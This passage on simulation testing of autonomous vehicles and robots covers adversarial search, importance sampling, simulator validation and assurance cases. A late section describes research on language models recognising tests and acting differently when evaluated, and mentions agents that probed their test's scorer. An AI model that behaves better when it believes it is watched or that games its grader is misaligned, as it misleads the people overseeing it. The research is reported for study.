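The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, or RAPT, looks for such pairs. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it for military test ranges, which can run only a few live tests. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) defines a performance boundary as where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. In the paper's example, an underwater drone has to reach a goal and return to a recovery point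 before its battery runs out. Three obstacles, each 400 metres square, can lie anywhere in the area, so six numbers describe a scenario. The tool scores whether the drone reached the goal and whether it got back.

RAPT begins with a few simulated runs and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high, refits the model and repeats. It looks for steep changes to find boundaries between different outcomes, and for high uncertainty so that it doesn't keep testing the same boundary. Finally, it groups runs with similar results and picks out neighbouring runs from different groups.

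The engineers first tried the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew. It covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs needed by Latin hypercube sampling, a standard method that spreads runs evenly. But the number of runs rose sharply when they added a third variable, so guided search only eases the problem of too many combinations.

Randomness in a simulation makes the boundaries between outcomes harder to find. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added navigation drift and varying currents to the simulation. One scenario, run three times, produced a complete success, a safe return without completing the mission, and a completed mission with a safety violation. As the drift increased, the boundaries spread until the tool classified the entire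 test space as a boundary.

The engineers avoided this problem by grouping runs by continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of pass or fail. The choice of measure affects the diagnosis. In one pair of runs chosen by pass or fail, the drone made the same decisions both times but clipped a forbidden area in one of them. In a pair chosen by distance, it decided to turn for home at a different point in each run. Without looking inside the software, the engineers concluded that the drone's navigation was unreliable but its decision-making was stable. They acknowledged that this approach is limited, because an outside observer often can't tell whether two different results come from two different behaviours.

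Test ranges can use the pairs to decide which scenarios to try with a real vehicle. Testers learn little from a day at sea on a scenario where the drone almost always succeeds or almost always fails. According to Haugh and colleagues, testers then use the physical test results to correct the simulator and the design. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a thesis on the algorithms behind RAPT, describes its use at naval testing facilities to identify conditions that trigger faults in underwater vehicles.

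### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Simulation can use a learned adversary to find failures and importance sampling to estimate how often they would normally occur. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to make dangerous moves, and recorded how much more often each move occurred than in normal traffic. They then used these ratios to weight each crash and estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

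Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because normal traffic gave the program hardly any examples of danger to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every moment when a crash was not realistically possible and joined the remaining moments together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The other cars drive normally except at selected moments, when a selected car makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. Most steps therefore leave the weights unchanged, which also keeps them manageable.

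They tested the method on 400-metre drives along a simulated two-lane highway:

| | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, so each crash counted on average as 1/20,000 of a crash. The method needed about 2,100 times fewer tests. Across the experiments, including those with a real car on a test track surrounded by virtual traffic, the researchers report speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

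They also report that the weighted crash rates matched those of normal traffic. But normal traffic produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million tests, so the crash rate used for comparison has a standard error of about 16%. The comparison is even weaker for less common types of crash.

In one of the researchers' failed attempts, the training program learned only from traffic that it was already controlling. It caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. As in the example of the car with two faults, the learned distribution gave an underestimate that looked reliable. The researchers noticed only because they had the rate from normal traffic to compare it with.

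Simulators of this kind move cars around on a map, while newer ones generate the images a car's cameras would record. GAIA-2, which the British driverless-car company Wayve presented in 2025, produces video from several cameras at once, and its users can specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. An adversary could therefore search for images that the perception software misreads, which it can't do in a simulator that gives the planner a list of objects directly.

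Generated video is less suited to measuring failure rates. Importance sampling needs the real probability of every disturbance, and a video generator can show a pedestrian with an umbrella in a snowstorm without providing the probability of meeting one. A failure may also come from a flaw in the video, so testers first have to establish how well the simulator matches reality.

### Steering by internal readings

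The searches described so far judge a run by what the vehicle does. Haugh and colleagues proposed adding cognitive instrumentation to RAPT, which would show why performance falls short as well as where. They did not test the idea, but internal readings could plausibly help.

They can show that a decision is about to change before it does. In this invented example, a car's planner chooses between braking and keeping its speed as a pedestrian walks towards the road:

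| Pedestrian's distance from the lane | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of braking | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 42 | 12 | 30 | Brake |
| 2 m | 32 | 12 | 20 | Brake |
| 3 m | 22 | 12 | 10 | Brake |

The three runs look the same from outside, so a search program can't use that behaviour to choose a direction. But the margin falls by 10 for each metre, so the decision should change at about 4 metres, and the next two runs can be at 3.9 and 4.1 metres. The testers then have to decide whether keeping speed at that distance is a mistake, because a change of decision is not in itself a failure.

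If a neural network outputs no costs, the search can use other signals, such as the gap between the network's two most probable answers or the disagreement among several networks. The signal must predict failure for the search to help. Token confidence predicted failure about as well as guessing in Gu and colleagues' tests, so a search guided by it would probably do no better than a random one. A search for uncertain cases will also avoid those where the network is confidently wrong, so testers should reserve some runs for situations in which it seems sure.

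Internal readings can also reduce the number of simulation runs needed to measure rare failures. Suppose a collision requires the detector to lose a pedestrian (one run in 100), the software to go a full second without finding her again (one in 100 of those), and her to step into the lane during that second (one in 100 of those), so that it happens once in a million runs. In a method called splitting, testers save the simulator's state whenever the detector loses the pedestrian and start many new runs from there, then do the same at the next stage. In the ideal case, where the runs at each stage are independent, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 30,000 runs per stage, or 90,000 in all, compared with 100 million without splitting.

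Testers could not do this by watching the car from outside, because a car that has lost track of a pedestrian may drive exactly like one that has not. The method also misses the same kind of failure as importance sampling. The estimate would leave out a collision in which the car tracked the pedestrian perfectly but chose the wrong action, because that collision would never pass through the first stage.

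### Many failures, one cause

An adversary that has found one weakness tends to exploit it repeatedly, so fifty simulated collisions may come from fifty faults or from one. Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions by hand, using the flight paths and the instructions the pilots received, but could not confirm some of their explanations. In one TCAS failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. The researchers suspected that TCAS had misjudged how fast the other aircraft was climbing or descending, which it estimates from altitudes rounded to 25 feet. The true rate was available in the simulator, so comparing it with a recording of TCAS's own estimate would have shown whether they were right.

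Testers can use internal records to group failures by the earliest mistake that contributed to the crash instead of by how the crash looked. They can then check the grouping with a substitution test. If they suspect that 46 of 50 collisions happened because the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, they restore those positions and replay all 50 with the same random seeds. The collisions that no longer happen depended on that fault.

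The smaller group can be the more important one. Suppose the 50 collisions came from importance sampling, and the 46 have an average weight of 10⁻⁹ while the other four have an average weight of 10⁻⁷. The total weights are 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the four collisions account for nearly nine times as much of the real risk, and developers should probably fix their cause first. With only four examples, though, that ratio is very uncertain, so testers should look for more collisions of the same kind before relying on it.

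## How far can a simulated result be trusted?

Testers can trust a simulated result only for the uses and conditions in which they have compared the simulator with reality. A simulator that predicts a car's stopping distance well on dry asphalt may be badly wrong on ice, and its accuracy on braking is no evidence that it correctly predicts whether a camera would detect a pedestrian at night. When a search program finds a crash in simulation, testers still have to check whether the real car could crash in the same way.

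### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) requires a simulation to be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that programmers implemented the model correctly. Validation checks that the model represents the real system accurately. Accreditation is an official's certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

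Suppose a simulator should calculate braking distance as *v*²/2*a*, which gives 22.5 metres for a car braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s. If a programmer leaves out the 2, the simulator gives 45 metres, and verification should reveal the mistake. If the formula is right but the real car decelerates at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the true distance is about 28 metres, and only a comparison with the real car will reveal the error. An official might then accredit the simulator for dry roads alone.

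A simulator's intended use determines which outputs matter, which conditions it has to cover and how large an error is acceptable. Placing a parked car half a metre from its true position hardly affects an estimate of journey times, but it could hide a collision. For operational tests, the department therefore requires a new accreditation for every new use, though work from earlier accreditations can shorten the process.

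Testers also have to choose which measure to compare between the simulator and live tests. The guidebook advises against overall mission success, which is uncertain and hard to estimate from live tests. If a drone succeeds in seven of ten live missions, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93% (with 95% confidence), so the result is consistent with both a simulator that predicts 50% and one that predicts 90%. The range at which the drone detects a vehicle is a better choice. If ten live measurements average 8 kilometres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is accurate to within about 0.4 kilometres, which is enough to reject a simulator that predicts 9.

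With few live tests, a statistical comparison of simulated and live results may find no difference simply because there is too little data. The Department of Defense treats such comparisons as a guide to the decision and expects experts to judge whether a difference matters in practice.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

A test can combine real and simulated parts. The US military distinguishes live elements (real people operating real equipment), virtual elements (real people operating simulated equipment) and constructive elements (simulated people operating simulated equipment). For example, a real drone might fly over a test range alongside an escort flown by a pilot in a flight simulator, while a computer generates twenty enemy aircraft. All of them exchange positions over a network, so the drone can respond to the simulated aircraft. The Department of Defense recommends this kind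 of testing in its guidebook on autonomous systems.

Carmakers use similar mixtures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) gives as examples a real vehicle that interacts with virtual traffic, and a physical control computer that processes simulated observations.

Replacing one simulated part at a time with its real counterpart can show where a simulator goes wrong. If a car takes a bend too wide in full simulation but correctly when the real vehicle follows the same commands, the simulator's model of the vehicle is probably at fault. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the sources of error this way. It compares how real and simulated vehicles respond to identical commands, and separately compares real sensor data with data that mix real and simulated content.

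Mixed tests have errors of their own. If the network delivers a virtual pedestrian's position 100 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres before receiving it. If the virtual traffic reaches the car as a ready-made list of objects, the test doesn't exercise the detector. Some simulators also give different results when testers repeat the same run. If the closest distance to a pedestrian varies by half a metre between repeats, a difference of 30 centimetres from the road test is no evidence of a flaw in the model.

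### The right crash rate for the wrong reasons

A simulator can reproduce a car's real crash rate even if the simulated crashes have different causes. Suppose a car's detector misses one real pedestrian in 100, and half of those misses end in a crash. The simulated pedestrians are easier to see, so the detector misses only one in 1,000 of them, but the simulated brakes are too weak, which can cause enough extra crashes to bring the total back to the real rate.

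| Crashes per 1,000 encounters | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| After a missed detection | 5 | 0.5 |
| After braking too weakly | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Halving the number of missed detections would prevent half the crashes on the road but only 5% of those in this simulator. Developers who relied on it might well work on the brakes instead, which would prevent no real crashes. A comparison of crash rates would still validate the simulator.

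Internal records can expose such a mismatch. Testers reconstruct a recorded drive in the simulator, run the same software on both versions and compare the results stage by stage:

| Stage | Real run | Simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pedestrian at 31 m | Pedestrian at 42 m |
| Prediction | Enters the lane | Enters the lane |
| Plan | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 3 m/s² |
| Outcome | Stops in time | Stops in time |

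Both cars stop, but the simulated one detects the pedestrian 11 metres earlier than the real one. If they were travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 5 m/s², each would need 40 metres to stop, so the simulated car would stop in time and the real one would hit the pedestrian.

Comparing plans alone can miss this kind of difference. *RealEngine* (2025), a paper on a driving simulator, reports that the scores of planned paths differed by only about 1% between real sensor data and simulated copies of it. But two quite different paths can have the same score. The developers also left out every sequence with a score of zero, and those may include the plans that failed worst.

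### Comparing the evidence behind a decision

For a neural network without readable stages, testers can compare activations. But many activations have no effect on the output, so a large difference may be harmless and a small one may matter. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, instead compared which parts of an image a network relied on. Their method has four steps:

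1. Give the network a real photograph and note its output.
2. Search for a small change to the photograph that shifts the output by a set amount.
3. Record how much each part of the photograph had to change. The result is a map of the evidence that decided the output.
4. Do the same with the synthetic version of the scene, and average the squared differences between the two maps.

In one study, ten image generators each made a synthetic version of every photograph in a set of 96 driving scenes. Three perception networks then processed the images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked the lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons between a photograph and its synthetic version, or 15%, the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and for agreement between the network's two outputs, but also high for mismatch in the evidence behind those outputs.

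The researchers measured how strongly agreement in output correlated with agreement in evidence on 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators had not seen in training. The rank correlations between output agreement and evidence distance were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02 for the three networks, so matching outputs were almost useless for predicting whether the evidence matched.

The 15% is hard to interpret because the researchers ranked the images against one another, so some would probably count as mismatched even with a very good simulator. Output agreement was also poor overall. With the baseline generator, the areas the network marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average.

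The near-zero correlations could also mean that the evidence maps are mostly noise. However, when Safaei and colleagues planted a known difference in evidence, their method detected it and output agreement did not. For two of the three networks, though, the ranking of the generators depended on the method used to find the evidence, so it was unreliable. The maps are better suited to finding suspicious images than to choosing between simulators.

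Researchers have also tried to use this measure to improve the synthetic images. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why output agreement is a poor target. Tuning the generator for it reduced the output error by 74% for one pair of images but made the evidence match 16% worse. Tuning for matching evidence as well improved the match on average for all three networks. In the 2026 study, however, retraining the generators this way gave no significant improvement. The researchers had changed both the training method and the evaluation, so they couldn't tell which was responsible.

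The method also requires a real photograph of the same scene. Crashes that an adversary finds in simulation usually have no real counterpart, so testers can only check the simulator against recordings of similar real scenes.

### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can reduce the number of real tests needed. Suppose a car keeps an average of 2.6 metres from the nearest vehicle in 20 real tests. In simulated copies of the same 20 scenarios the average is 2.9 metres, and in 10,000 other simulated scenarios from the same mix of conditions it is 2.5 metres. The 20 scenarios were apparently easier than usual, by 0.4 metres in simulation, so 2.6 metres is probably too high an estimate of the car's real average across that mix.

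Statisticians call this correction the method of control variates. Write *F* for the real result and *G* for the simulated result in the same scenario:

estimate = average *F* − *β* × (average *G* in the paired scenarios − average *G* in the others)

With *β* = 0.8, the estimate is 2.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 2.28 metres. If the simulator added a metre to every distance, both simulated averages would rise by a metre and the estimate would stay the same. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones.

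How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulated runs, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the paired tests, where

Var(*F* − *βG*) = Var(*F*) − 2*β* Cov(*F*, *G*) + *β*² Var(*G*)

This is smallest when *β* = Cov(*F*, *G*)/Var(*G*), which gives

Var(*F* − *βG*) = (1 − *ρ*²) Var(*F*)

The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so the same factor gives the share of real tests that testers still need.

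| Correlation | 1 − *ρ*² | Real tests needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 99 |

With *n* paired tests and *k* extra simulated ones, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*). In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real car at intersections, using 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones. The variance of their estimate of the closest distance to another vehicle fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. The correlation *ρ* was 0.995, so the number of simulated drives was the main limit on the reduction.

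The same researchers had much less success with a four-legged robot. The correlation between its real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the 200 paired tests, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

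Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found smaller savings with a robot arm. They saved just over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, just over 20% at 0.59, and none at −0.05. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.72 would allow them to save about half. Their method fixes *β* at 1, which is usually not the best value, and its confidence intervals have to hold even for small samples. They warn that control-variate intervals can miss the true average more often than stated when there are few real trials, because testers must estimate the variance from those same trials.

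Pairing is often impossible because testers can't recreate a real scenario in the simulator, or because the real data come from an older version of the software. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on whatever related data exist, including simulations and records of earlier versions, to predict the real result. It then corrects the network's average error using real tests of the current version that were kept out of training. The variance fell by up to 38.4%. Developers can therefore use old test miles after a software update without assuming that the new version drives like the old one.

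All of these methods estimate averages, so they are little help with rare failures. If a car crashes once in 10,000 drives, 138 real drives will almost certainly include no crash, so testers can't use them to check the simulator's crash rate. They can check a related quantity, such as the closest distance, but they have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary distances is also accurate for crashes.

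### Conditions that nobody modelled

If a simulator doesn't model low sun reflecting off wet roads, it can't produce a crash caused by that glare, however many times testers run it. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance and shrinks with more runs, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information and doesn't shrink with more runs under the same conditions.

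When testers know what information is missing, they can report a range. If a car might brake at 3 to 5 m/s² on an unmeasured gravel road, its stopping distance from 15 m/s is between 22.5 and 37.5 metres. A million runs at an assumed 4 m/s² would give a precise but misleading 28.1 metres. Testers can't report a range for something they didn't think of, such as glare. They may discover such a gap from a real test or from cars in service, for instance when a novelty measure keeps raising alarms at sunset.

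### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently in a simulation because it can detect that it is in one. This is a particular concern with language-model agents, whose simulated world may be an invented company with invented emails. If an agent recognises the set-up and acts more carefully than usual, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in service.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a ROC-AUC of 83%, against 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chat. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not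 do so unprompted while working on a task.

Researchers have therefore looked in the activations for signs that a model recognises a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Meta's language model Llama 3.3. The probes separated test prompts from real ones and classified existing safety tests as tests. They might be responding to format, since test questions often list several answers and real users rarely do. Testers could check this by rewriting real requests as exam questions and test questions as ordinary requests. As with any probe, they would still need to intervene on the activations to find out whether the information the probes detect changes the model's behaviour.

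Tim Hua and colleagues tried such an intervention in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to write a particular kind of label in its code more often when it recognised a test. By adding a direction to the model's activations, they made it write code as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was a test. They had taken the direction from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing the planted habit. But they needed to know the habit to tell that the intervention had worked. If the habit were unknown, testers couldn't easily tell whether the steered model was behaving normally or the steering had created new behaviour.

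All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn about their test's scorer, and they would not have had a scorer in ordinary use.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

No single test can show that an autonomous system is safe enough to use, so developers combine their evidence in an assurance case. This is a written argument that starts from one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems. For a driverless car limited to 30 mph in one city, part of the argument might look like this:

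| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians early enough | Track tests with dummies, compared with the detector's records |
| It avoids the pedestrians it detects | Simulated runs, corrected with paired real ones |
| Past failures won't recur for the same reason | Replays of the recorded failures with the repaired software |
| The city's roads resemble the tested conditions | Data from cars in service |

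Setting out the argument this way shows which claims have little support. In this example, no evidence covers the case where the detector finds a pedestrian late, because neither the track tests nor the simulated runs examine detection and avoidance together.

Weak evidence can also look strong if several items rest on the same assumption. Suppose three kinds of test each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But suppose all three use the same model of how pedestrians move, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that hides the fault. The chance that all three miss it is then at least 5%, which is 50 times higher, even though each test on its own still has a 10% chance of missing it.

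*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes this risk in a simulation of a robot that sorts surgical instruments. On average, 97.5% of the robot's placements passed their checks, but those checks also ran inside the simulation. If the simulator has the wrong position for a tray, the robot can put an instrument in the wrong place and every later check can accept it. The paper recommends calibrating positions, contact and timing against independent physical measurements.

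Developers can look for shared assumptions by listing what each piece of evidence depends on, such as a simulator, a set of training pictures or a team's judgement about which conditions matter. If most of the evidence depends on one item, a test that doesn't depend on it is worth more than another that does. If that item is a model of pedestrian movement, for example, a few hours of video from real crossings might be more useful than another million simulated runs.

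The safety case also has to change as cars in service produce new data. Suppose the simulator predicted 20 emergency stops in 10,000 miles and the fleet makes 60 over the same distance. Even if nobody was hurt, an error that large means every claim that relies on the simulator needs checking again. Internal records of the 60 stops can show whether the simulator had too few pedestrians, made them too easy to detect or wrongly predicted how the planner would respond.
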